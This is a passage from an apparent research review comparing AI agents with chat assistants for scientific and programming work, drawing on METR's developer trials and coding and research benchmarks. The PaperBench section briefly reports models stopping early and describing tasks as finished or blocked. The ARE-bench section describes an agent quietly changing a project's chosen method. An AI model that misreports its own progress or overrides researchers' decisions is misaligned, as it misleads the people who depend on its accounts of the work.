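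Two small studies deal with one part of scientific work, turning data into charts and images. In *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026), people using visualization software with a chat assistant took four minutes per task on average and got 91.7% of tasks right. An agent working alone was significantly faster but got only 79.2% right. Nobody was there to catch the agent's mistakes, so this comparison does not measure how a person and an agent would do together. A third tool changed the software's interface to guide people while they did the task themselves. They took three minutes on average and got everything right. A better assistant that leaves the person in control may therefore provide part of an agent's time savings.

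*HiLSVA* (2026) compared three settings of one agent for scientific visualization that gave people different amounts of control. Its 12 participants took 13.5 minutes per task in the setting with the most human involvement, 11.7 minutes in the middle one and 9.8 minutes when the agent ran fully automatically. Tasks therefore took about 37% longer with the most human involvement than with full automation, though times varied by several minutes from person to person. Participants answered nearly all the questions about the data correctly. When they could choose the setting for the last task, seven chose full automation and five chose to keep more control. All three settings use an agent, so these results are evidence of how much moving from Level 4 towards Level 3 slows the work. The delay would be longer for experiments that run overnight, because an agent that needs approval would have to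 wait until somebody wakes up.

Only one of these comparisons involved AI researchers. In *Dr. Claw*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a workspace around existing coding agents. The researcher sets the goals and makes the main decisions, while the agent searches the literature, writes and runs code, and drafts text. Seven PhD-level AI researchers, from areas such as medical AI and large language models, used the workspace for three weeks. Song and colleagues then compared the researchers' work in it with their work using ordinary chat assistants, such as ChatGPT, and with no AI. The comparison covered developing an idea, running an experiment and writing a paper.

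The seven researchers took less time on experiments and on writing with the agent workspace than with chat assistants (p = 0.047 for each, after correction for multiple comparisons). That is the lowest value the test can give with seven people, and it requires all seven to have been faster with the workspace. Raters who did not know which tool had produced the work also gave the workspace the highest scores, but its lead over chat assistants was not statistically significant at any stage.

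The study's design weakens the evidence from these consistent results. The study logged work live only in the new workspace. For work with chat assistants or without AI, the researchers recalled tasks from the past month and estimated how long they had taken, so the tasks may have differed in difficulty as well as in the tool used. The study recorded times in bands, such as under an hour or between an hour and a day, that are too broad to give a reliable ratio. The figures for experiments exclude the time models took to run. The people who built the workspace also ran the study.

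The time taken to develop ideas did not differ significantly between the agent workspace and chat assistants (p = 0.125). This could mean the gap is narrower in conceptual work, but seven people recalling different tasks are too few to establish that.

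## Randomized trials of AI help against no AI help

Most randomized trials of AI in programming compare people who are allowed to use AI with people who are not. These trials can help estimate the gap between agents and chat assistants only if each group with AI had just one kind of tool. In the best-known trial, run by METR in early 2025, participants with AI had agents, chat assistants and autocomplete.

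### METR's early-2025 trial

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI saved programmers time. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and found that AI features significantly reduced the time they spent on it. In another experiment, people with GitHub Copilot wrote a simple web server in 56% less time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, doubted such results would carry over to ordinary work. Tasks written for experiments usually require little knowledge of existing code, and a simple web server probably resembles many programs in a model's training data.

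The trial involved 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code. At least 40 of the 246 tasks were in machine-learning libraries such as scikit-learn and GPT-NeoX, so the trial covers some code that AI researchers use, though not research itself.

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other work they already wanted to do, ideally in pieces of two hours or less. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, which METR paid for, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was forbidden, they could use search engines but no generative AI, not even autocomplete. They typically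 recorded their screens, and they reported their active time on each task, which is close to hands-on time and includes any changes a reviewer asked for.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Given a description of the trial, machine learning experts forecast savings of 38% and economics experts forecast 39%.

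The 19% comes from a regression that allows for how big each task was. Let $T_i$ be the time task $i$ took, $\hat{T}_i$ the developer's forecast of its time without AI, and $\text{AI}_i$ equal 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. Then

$$\log T_i=\alpha+\beta\,\text{AI}_i+\delta\log\hat{T}_i+\varepsilon_i$$

and $e^{\beta}$ is the ratio of time with AI to time without it, here 1.19. A plain comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but by the developers' own forecasts the tasks with AI happened to be slightly larger. Because the equation uses logarithms, a ten-minute task that takes twice as long counts as much as a two-hour task that takes twice as long.

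### Explanations for the slowdown

Becker and colleagues labelled what developers were doing in 74 screen recordings to see how they spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more.

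Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other ten. They caution that 246 tasks are too few to test each explanation properly.

One of the five explanations is that the developers expected too much of AI. Someone who notices that a tool is slowing them down can stop using it, but these developers did not notice. Another is that they knew their projects very well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had most experience with. The other three are that the AI did worse in large, complicated projects, lacked unwritten knowledge such as why an odd-looking line had to stay, and was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of developers said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem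 with AI before throwing the result away and writing the code by hand.

Most developers used models that were among the best available, so weak models do not explain the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors in both conditions were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor does not explain it either. Errors in reporting time do not seem to matter, because on tasks with usable recordings the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the developers' own reports. Developers who completed every assigned task were 21% slower with AI.

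One possible explanation is that people gave up some speed for comfort. Some found working with AI less tiring, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

The slowdown is more relevant to training code that a laboratory's engineers have maintained for years than to the short new scripts that many alignment experiments need and nobody will maintain. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. One developer who had never used Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought a task involving them would have taken three more hours without AI. Becker and colleagues also had early evidence that an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working alone could often write the core of a solution to tasks in these projects, but left out documentation and tests or broke style rules. Those failings matter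 much less in a script for a single experiment than in a library with thousands of users.

### Three kinds of tool in one group

Developers used Cursor's agent on 55% of the tasks that allowed AI and Cursor's chat on 48%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so developers must have used both on some tasks. The agent could search the project, edit files, run commands and correct its own mistakes, while the chat was more like a chatbot on the web. Developers used autocomplete on the vast majority of the tasks that allowed AI. They prompted no model in about one in six of the recorded tasks that allowed AI.

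The 19% slowdown therefore measures the effect of allowing developers to use this whole mixture of tools, not the effect of agents or chat assistants alone. If developers had used only the agent on half of the tasks and only the chat on the other half, an average slowdown of 19% could mean that tasks took 10% less time with the agent and 48% more with the chat, or the reverse.

Becker and colleagues do not report separate effects for agent and chat. Even separate averages would not show which tool helped more, because the developers chose the tool after seeing the task. If they turned to the agent when a task was hard, or when the chat had already failed, the agent would look slow even if it had helped. Researchers would have to assign the tool at random to separate its effect from the effect of how developers chose it.

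The developers' lack of practice with agents makes the result still harder to interpret. Nearly all had used chatbots such as ChatGPT, but only 44% had used Cursor. METR's training only required developers to show that they could get the agent to change a file, accept the change and undo it. One participant later wrote that they had relied on autocomplete and web chatbots and had little experience with agents. They doubted that their inexperience mattered much, because the agent was easy to learn, and instead blamed its failure to follow the project's conventions. Another could not remember whether they had used agents at all before starting.

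There is little data on whether practice with AI tools helps. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each person's first eight tasks with AI made no clear difference. The only developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of Cursor use was about 25% faster with AI, but a second developer, who later told METR that they had misreported their experience and had over 100 hours, was slower. Including the second developer's tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero. Hours in Cursor are also a poor measure of practice with agents, since a person can spend them all on autocomplete.

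### The follow-up of late 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported its results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Agents such as Claude Code and Codex had spread among open-source developers during 2025. The new trial had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than the earlier ones. METR again randomly chose which tasks allowed AI.

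| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, time with AI fell from 1.19 times the time without it to 0.82 times. At face value, AI-assisted work became about 1.45 times as fast relative to unassisted work. Agents may not explain this improvement, because models had also improved and six of the original developers did not return. The ranges for the two trials also overlap, so little may have changed. Developers in the second trial could still use any AI tool, so its results don't isolate the effect of agents any more than the earlier ones do.

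METR believes that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The main reason is selection bias, a distortion caused by which people and tasks end up in a study. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work without AI.

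An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks to do.

| Task | Number | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine fix | 8 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Large job that suits AI | 2 | 10 | 1 |

All ten tasks would take 36 hours without AI and 16.4 hours with it, a saving of 54%. But the developer dreads having to do a large job by hand and submits only the eight routine fixes, which take 16 hours without AI and 14.4 with it, a saving of 10%. The trial therefore estimates an uplift of 1.1x when the true figure for the ten tasks is 2.2x, even though the random assignment was fair and the developer reported every hour honestly. METR's regression gives every task equal weight regardless of length, so with all ten tasks it would find a saving of about 42%, still four times what it would find with the routine fixes alone.

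Real developers may be wrong about which tasks AI will shorten. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. In the first trial, AI did not slow developers down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of a third or more. Their forecasts therefore pointed in the right direction but were much too optimistic. If the same is true of the tasks they withheld, including them would raise the estimate, but by less than the developers would guess. However, the withheld tasks were probably more extreme than anything in the data, so the 12% speedup is a poor guide to them.

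Some of the withheld work may also be tasks nobody would do by hand. If the large jobs in the example are such "Cadillac tasks", counting each as nine hours saved overstates their value. The trial would then underestimate speed uplift by a lot but value uplift by much less.

The first trial may have had the same problem on a smaller scale. One participant later said they had left out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended new work because it was hard to describe as a neat task.

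METR reports other problems that it considers less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandoned the tasks that were taking longest, the finished tasks make work without AI look faster than it was.

Running several agents at once distorts measurements of the time spent on each task. Suppose a developer uses agents on two tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and finishes both in an hour by switching between them. The developer should log half an hour per task, and logging the full hour for each would make it appear that AI saved no time, even though the developer did twice as much work. This error mainly affects people who use agents in parallel, which is hard to do with a chat assistant when a person has to run every command.

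Recruiting might be easier for a trial that compared agents with chat assistants, since nobody would have to give up AI. But developers who rely on agents would still have a reason to hold back the tasks on which they expected an agent to help most, which are the tasks the trial would most need.

### A trial with only a chat assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a chat assistant by itself. They mainly studied whether using AI stops programmers from learning, but they also measured speed. The 52 participants used Python at least once a week and had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and retrieving records and dealing with missing ones.

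All participants had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant could see the participant's code and write complete, correct solutions to both tasks, but it could not put them in the file or run them. This is Level 1 (text answers only), except that participants did not have to paste their code into the chat.

The group with the assistant averaged about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.391). The difference is surprisingly small given that the assistant could have solved both tasks at once.

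In the recordings, some participants spent up to 11 minutes in total typing questions or thinking about what to type, and some took as long as six minutes over a single question. The nine who pasted the AI's code into the file finished fastest. Another nine retyped the code by hand and took about as long as people without AI. Four participants who repeatedly asked the assistant to check their code or find faults in it averaged 31 minutes, while four others who asked only for code and pasted it in averaged 19.5. These groups are tiny, and people who were already stuck probably asked for more help.

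An agent would have made the pasting and retyping unnecessary, and Shen and Tamkin expect that writing questions takes more time with chat assistants than with agents. But participants spent much of this time learning. Of the 25 participants whose sessions the researchers could analyse, 21 asked for explanations and only 16 asked for any code. People who want to understand a new library will spend some of that time with either tool. Despite the explanations, the group with AI scored 17 percentage points lower than the group without it on a quiz about Trio afterwards.

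The small saving partly reflects the study's design, so it is not a general estimate of what a chat assistant contributes. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, so the 35-minute limit reduced the measured saving. In a pilot with 20 people, the assistant saved a statistically significant amount of time (p = 0.03), and 90% of the people with it finished both tasks, compared with 60% of those without it. People without AI in the pilot lost time to Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main study. The hints probably removed one of the things the assistant was most useful for.

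Dividing METR's late-2025 result by Shen and Tamkin's would not give the gap between agents and chat assistants. METR's developers were experts on their own projects and used a mixture of tools and newer models, while Shen and Tamkin's participants were learning an unfamiliar library with an older model.

### Comparing models on a fixed task

One way to avoid the refusals is to give everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, published in November, in which participants had eight hours of active time to make the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further, run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned each participant either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its stronger Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

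This figure compares one model with another, so it doesn't measure the uplift over working without AI. But it is larger than the 1.45-fold change between METR's two developer trials, so better models, rather than the spread of agents, could plausibly explain all of that change.

Because the task is fixed, participants also can't withhold the work that suits AI best, although people who dislike the conditions can still decline to join. Researchers could use the same design to compare agents with chat assistants by varying the tool instead of the model.

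## Benchmarks of models with and without the ability to run code

In experiments with people, the effect of a tool's ability to act is hard to separate from the effects of skill, practice and choice of task. Benchmarks avoid this problem by testing the model alone, on a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring. Researchers can give a model the same tasks with and without tools. The difference in scores measures how much the ability to act helps the model, which is only part of how much it helps a researcher.

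### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task on 30% of its attempts. If it can run a reliable test after each attempt and try again when the test fails, its chance of success within five independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.3)^5\approx 0.83$$

Without the test, the extra attempts help much less, because nobody knows which of the five answers is right.

Testing helps even more in work with many steps. Suppose a task has twenty steps, the model gets each one right 90% of the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. The model then completes the task correctly $0.9^{20}$ of the time, or 12%. If it detects each failure and retries that step once, both attempts at a step fail only 1% of the time. The success rate for the whole task rises to $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, although each attempt at a step is still right only 90% of the time.

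A person using a chat assistant can get the same improvement by running the tests themselves. For the twenty-step task, they would copy code, run it and report the result about 22 times.

Retries usually help less than this arithmetic suggests, because attempts at the same task are not independent. A model that averages 30% may solve three tasks in ten every time and never solve the other seven, in which case retrying achieves nothing. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury et al., 2024) tested agents on 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. OpenAI's o1-preview did well enough to earn a medal on 16.9% of its attempts. With eight attempts per contest, it reached that level at least once in 34.1% of contests, compared with the 77% expected if every attempt at every contest had had a 16.9% chance.

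However, an attempt that builds on the previous failure can do better than a fresh attempt, as in the repair of the failed training run.

### SWE-bench, SWE-agent and Agentless

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a report of a bug or a missing feature, and its change to the code must pass a set of tests. In an early approach, a search program picked the files that best matched the report, and the model wrote its change in a single answer without running any code. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the problems this way.

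In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) put the same model in a loop and gave it commands for searching the project, viewing and editing files, and running programs. It then solved 12.47% of the problems, nearly ten times as many. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the share rose from 3.79% to 10.46%. On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 problems, they also tested GPT-4 Turbo as an agent with only an ordinary command line.

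| GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite | Problems solved | Average cost of a solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer, using files found by search | 2.67% | $0.13 |
| Agent with an ordinary command line | 11.00% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | $1.67 |

The ordinary command line accounts for just over half of the improvement, and commands designed for the model account for the rest. For example, SWE-agent's editor rejects changes that contain certain basic errors and shows the model what is wrong.

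These figures are a poor estimate of the gap between an agent and a chat assistant, because people who use chat assistants don't have to submit the first answer unchecked. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *Agentless* that 4.3% of the reports in SWE-bench Lite contain the exact fix. GPT-4 Turbo solved only 2.67% of the problems in a single answer, so some of its failures may have been slips in applying a fix that the report already contained, and a person would have caught many of those slips.

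Xia and colleagues built Agentless to find out whether fixing such bugs required an agent. It is a fixed workflow that prompts the model to locate the fault, narrowing from files to functions to lines, and then to write 40 possible changes and a test that reproduces the problem. It runs this test and the project's existing tests on the candidate changes, discards the worst performers, and submits the most common change among the rest.

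Agentless with GPT-4o solved 32% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per problem. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53. Agentless had the best score of any open-source tool at the time, although several closed commercial products did better. The best of these solved 43%, but it also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its lead may have come from a better model.

Agentless's success is consistent with the gains expected from repeated attempts. A problem solved by SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo cost about as much as 13 single answers. If each of those answers had an independent 2.67% chance of being right, at least one would be right 30% of the time. The difficulty is then identifying the right one. For 42% of the problems, at least one of Agentless's 40 proposed changes was right, but it submitted a right one for only 32%. When it ran no tests and chose the most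 common change, it solved 25.7%. Many of the tests it wrote were faulty. Of the 213 that reproduced the reported problem, only 94 gave the correct result after the researchers applied the developers' own fix.

Agentless is therefore evidence that banning agentic AI might reduce performance much less than the single-answer scores suggest, as long as fixed programs that run code are still allowed. The loss would probably be greater in open-ended work, because the commercial agents did better than Agentless when a report gave no clue to where the fault was, and because a researcher would have to write a new sequence of steps for each new kind of task.

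Scores have since risen. *The End of Code Review* (2026) reports that the best systems solved more than 50% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, by late 2024 and more than 70% by late 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes SWE-bench as saturated, meaning models score about as high as the benchmark allows. The models themselves improved so much over this period that the higher scores are little evidence of how much the ability to run code helps.

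### Short fixes and long proofs

With newer models, taking away the ability to run code makes little difference to SWE-bench results. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2026) tested three agents on 200 of the benchmark's problems. In the strictest condition, the agents could read and edit files over many turns, but they were told not to run the project's code, and the software it needed was missing. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 63% of one set of problems under these restrictions and 64% without them, and it took 48% less time with the restrictions. Averaged over Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the difference in solve rate was 1.25 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

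One reason is that in 54% to 66% of cases, these two agents edited the code once and never changed it again. Another is that their tests missed errors, so the agents often had no sign that they should try again. When they submitted a wrong fix after running tests, it had passed those tests 81% to 100% of the time.

The models' training data may also have included these well-known projects, or even the fixes. Lin, Zhu and colleagues checked for this with an older open model, which solved 10% of the problems whether or not it could run code. This result offers limited reassurance because the older model failed in a different way. Its tests usually revealed that its fix was wrong, but it could not find a better one.

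*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) found a far larger effect in mathematics. A model receives a theorem and an ordinary written proof, and must translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 2.6% of 230 tasks in a single answer and 70.9% as an agent. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 1.3% and 64.3%, respectively.

To find out which tools mattered, Arnal and colleagues removed them from the agents on a smaller set of 72 tasks.

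| Tools available | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 43 to 44 | 36 to 38 |
| All except the library search engine | 44 | 35 |
| All except testing pieces of a proof | 45 | 36 |
| All except checking the whole project | 39 | 24 |
| No way to check a proof | 4 | 1 |
| Reading and editing files only | 1 | 1 |

Either way of checking could largely replace the other, but agents with neither solved almost nothing, even when they had many turns. Starting again also helped little, as three full runs by GPT-5.6 Sol together solved only one more task than the best single run. The benefit therefore came from correcting a proof in response to errors.

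The length of these tasks probably explains much of the difference from bug fixing. A bug fix may change only a few lines, whereas these tasks usually require new definitions and intermediate results. If a hypothetical model got each line of a 200-line proof right 98% of the time, it would get the whole proof right in less than 2% of attempts. Lean also checks every line correctly, while the agents fixing bugs relied on tests that often passed wrong answers.

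Alignment experiments have something in common with both. An experiment may need several hundred lines of new code that work together, and running it exposes many of the mistakes, as in Lean. But no program can certify that the experiment measured what the researcher intended. Unlike a correct bug fix, which is finished before anyone tests it, an experiment has no result until someone runs it.

Once an agent can run code, its exact set of tools seems to matter much less. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, 2026) compared two coding agents when each had its full set of tools, only a command line, or only a tool for executing code. The choice of tools affected cost but did not clearly change the share of tasks solved.

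### Agents on machine-learning research

Fixing a bug is a small part of research. Research-engineering benchmarks use larger machine-learning tasks, such as speeding up training code or reproducing a paper, and score the result automatically or against a list of requirements.

RE-Bench (Wijk et al., 2024) has seven tasks. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) describes each as a different machine-learning problem in which the aim is to reduce either a model's loss or a program's running time. On most of them, the agent can call a scoring function to check its progress, and this reliable test makes retries worthwhile. Agents did better than human experts when time was short, but the experts overtook them when both had longer.

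In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a broader kind of work. Agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from a 2024 conference without seeing the original code. Each agent had to write all the code and a script to run the experiments, which the researchers then ran on a fresh machine. Another model graded the work against 8,316 requirements that the researchers wrote with the papers' authors.

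The best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. People who had or were studying for a machine learning PhD attempted some of the same papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for an agent running OpenAI's o1. The agent led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and the people were ahead after 24 hours. Taking the best of three attempts favours the people somewhat, since the agent's score was an average.

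The scores for separate parts of the work show where the agents fell short.

| | Code written correctly | Code run successfully | Results reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Agent with o1, given 36 hours | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Best human attempts, three papers only | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |

Both agents could run commands, but nearly all their credit came from writing code, which a chat assistant can also do. Most of the models Starace and colleagues tested often stopped early, with output that described the task as either finished or blocked by a problem they could not solve. In early 2025, the ability to run commands did not yet add much on tasks this long, because the models used it poorly.

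MLE-bench agents had similar trouble. They had up to 24 hours and a graphics processor for each contest, but some stopped within minutes, and others started programs that overloaded the machine. The scaffold made a large difference. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of contests with a scaffold called AIDE, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds. AIDE keeps a branching record of the solutions tried and repeatedly prompts the model to improve one until time runs out. Extending the time limit to 100 hours raised its medal rate only to 11.8%.

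AIDE's advantage came partly from leaving fewer decisions to the model, which could not choose to stop. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, used a similar search to write scientific programs that maximise a score. Their system found 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-made methods on a public leaderboard. A fixed search may therefore do much of what people want from an agent in research with a good numerical score, if a restriction to non-agentic AI still allows the search to run code for hours.

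### Scores in late 2026

Agents now score close to the maximum on the more limited tasks. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later.

PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, which grades only whether the code looks correct. o1 scored 43.4% on it in 2025. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 93.0% that Alibaba's Qwen team reported for Qwen3.8-Max. That is a large improvement in writing research code, but it doesn't establish that the code runs or reproduces a paper's results. In the 2025 tests, o1's scores on Code-Dev and the full benchmark were only weakly correlated.

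Scores are much lower when agents must produce the results too. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) applies PaperBench's approach to 93 papers in fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, most of which need specialised simulation software. Graders rerun each submission from scratch and count a paper as fully reproduced if the submission earns more than 90% of the available credit. The best of ten combinations of model and scaffold fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers (14%), and none of the ten succeeded on 71 of them. Average partial scores ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%.

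The agents' main weakness seems to have changed since 2025. PaperBench's agents seldom got their code to run, while the newer agents often make good progress in building and running simulations but then fail to show that the results support the paper's claim. This comparison is rough because the fields and grading differ. Results in machine learning should be better than 14%, because the field's software is more uniform and more familiar to the models.

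ARE-bench is closer to researchers' everyday use of agents. Lin, Ren and colleagues took 75 requests from researchers' own sessions with agents, such as repairing a script or adding a table to a paper. They restored each project's files to their state at the time of the request, including old drafts and failed attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol met every requirement on 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 56.9%, while the other five models were below 40%.

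Many of the failures involved decisions the researcher had already made. Three of the weaker models passed about 69% of tasks when graders checked only the requested output and general good practice. Their pass rates fell to between 28% and 40% when graders also checked the work against earlier decisions and the contents of the project. In one task, two agents got a broken training run going again, but one changed how the program handled coordinates and how it matched its outputs to the correct answers, so it no longer used the method from the paper that the project followed.

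A chat assistant could suggest the same faulty repair, but the researcher would have to paste it in and might notice the mistake then.

The newer benchmarks don't replace MLE-bench, whose contests all end in a numerical score. AIRS-Bench, which *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses to test research agents, is closer to MLE-bench. It has 20 machine-learning tasks from leading papers and gives agents 24 hours with a powerful graphics processor. The agents get no starting code and must come up with their own ideas.

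### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, measures the time and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x over the starting code. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

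The 52x figure measures the speedup of the finished program, not a researcher's productivity. Anthropic warns that the figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Speedups also multiply, so if each successful change makes the program 20% faster, reaching 4x takes about 8 changes and reaching 52x takes about 22. By this count, Mythos Preview made a little under three times as much progress as the researcher, although later changes are often harder to find than early ones.

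The comparison between the two models shows very rapid progress at improving a program when someone has already set the goal and the scoring, which is one part of research. It doesn't show how much the ability to act contributes, because both models could run code. Finding that out would take a second test in which Mythos Preview wrote one optimised version without measuring anything. The difference between its two results would probably be large, since even experts often have to time a program to learn which change helped.

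This test also suits agents unusually well. Each trial of a small training program takes little time, the timer gives an exact score, and the checks catch many errors. An alignment experiment that takes two days to run allows far fewer retries in the same period, and its result may be ambiguous. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains far behind them in choosing goals.

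### Putting a person back in

Most of these benchmarks score an agent alone, sometimes next to a human expert. Measuring the productivity lost by restricting AI to answering questions requires comparing a person using an agent with a person using a chat assistant. PaperBench comes closest to including a person with a chat assistant, because its human participants could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so their lead over o1 may partly reflect help from AI. That lead also took them 48 hours of work, while an agent needs almost no hands-on time once it has started. A 12-hour run with o1 cost about $400.

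A person can make up for much of a chat assistant's lower success rate by running the code for it, but this takes time. Suppose a Lean proof needs 60 rounds of checking and correction, and each round takes a person two minutes of copying and pasting. These numbers are invented. A patient person could get the proof from a chat assistant with two hours of hands-on work, or from an agent with ten minutes spent writing the instruction and reading the result. The model's success rate on AutoformBench would be 3% as a chat assistant and 71% as an agent, but for this person the difference would be 12 times less hands-on work. For a proof that needed only three rounds, the chat assistant would take six minutes of hands-on work and the agent ten.

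The number of rounds therefore matters as much as the final score. In 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, Lin, Zhu and colleagues found an average of 8.8 test runs per problem. At two minutes per test, a person would need about 18 minutes to run them by hand. Running code helped the newer agents very little, so much of that time would be wasted, and a person who ran only the most informative tests might lose very little.

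Lin, Zhu and colleagues also limited agents to one or three test runs, a crude imitation of a person with limited patience. The older open model did best when limited to one. Long proofs would presumably need many more runs. Applying the same limit to research-engineering tasks would show how much of an agent's score a person could recover by hand in a few rounds of testing.

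## Research tasks that end in an answer

Copying code and results by hand takes little time when a task needs few rounds of it. Some research tasks seem to need none, because the researcher only wants a written answer, such as a number, a proof, an idea or a second opinion. The productivity gap between agents and question-answering AI should be smallest on these tasks. But a short answer can take thousands of actions to find, so the gap also depends on how the AI reached the answer.

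### Calculations in theoretical physics

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. They estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI, while experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Contributors often took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that nobody could guess or look up the new answer. One problem concerns the Page time, roughly the moment when the entropy of a black hole's radiation stops growing. The published calculation is for five dimensions and the new problem is for four, so the solver has to adapt the equations and write a program to solve them numerically. This took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

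OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for $116, or about $2.33 per problem. Several of its correct answers looked wrong at first because the experts had made subtle errors in their own solutions.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears that AI can do expert work just by answering questions, because every system in the test was an agent. Astra could search the web and write and run scripts. It solved 46 problems in what Chandra and colleagues call the "isolated" version of the test, which turned off only web search. Astra could run code in every version, so the test doesn't show how many problems it would have solved by reasoning alone.

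Astra seems to have used its tools a lot. Even without web access, it read about 470,000 tokens (pieces of words) per problem on average and wrote about 20,000. A model that answers in one go reads little more than the question.

A physicist with a chat assistant could probably still get many of these answers. Chandra and colleagues believe feedback from a person would substantially improve even the weakest agents they tested. If the assistant's script for the Page-time problem works the first time, the physicist only has to run one program and copy one result. The physicist would have more to do for a problem about fluid flowing over a flat plate, because the expected solution is a three-dimensional simulation that may need several attempts.

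Calculation also comes late in research. Physicists must first choose a theory, ask a good question about it and turn that question into something they can calculate. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are not good at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard.

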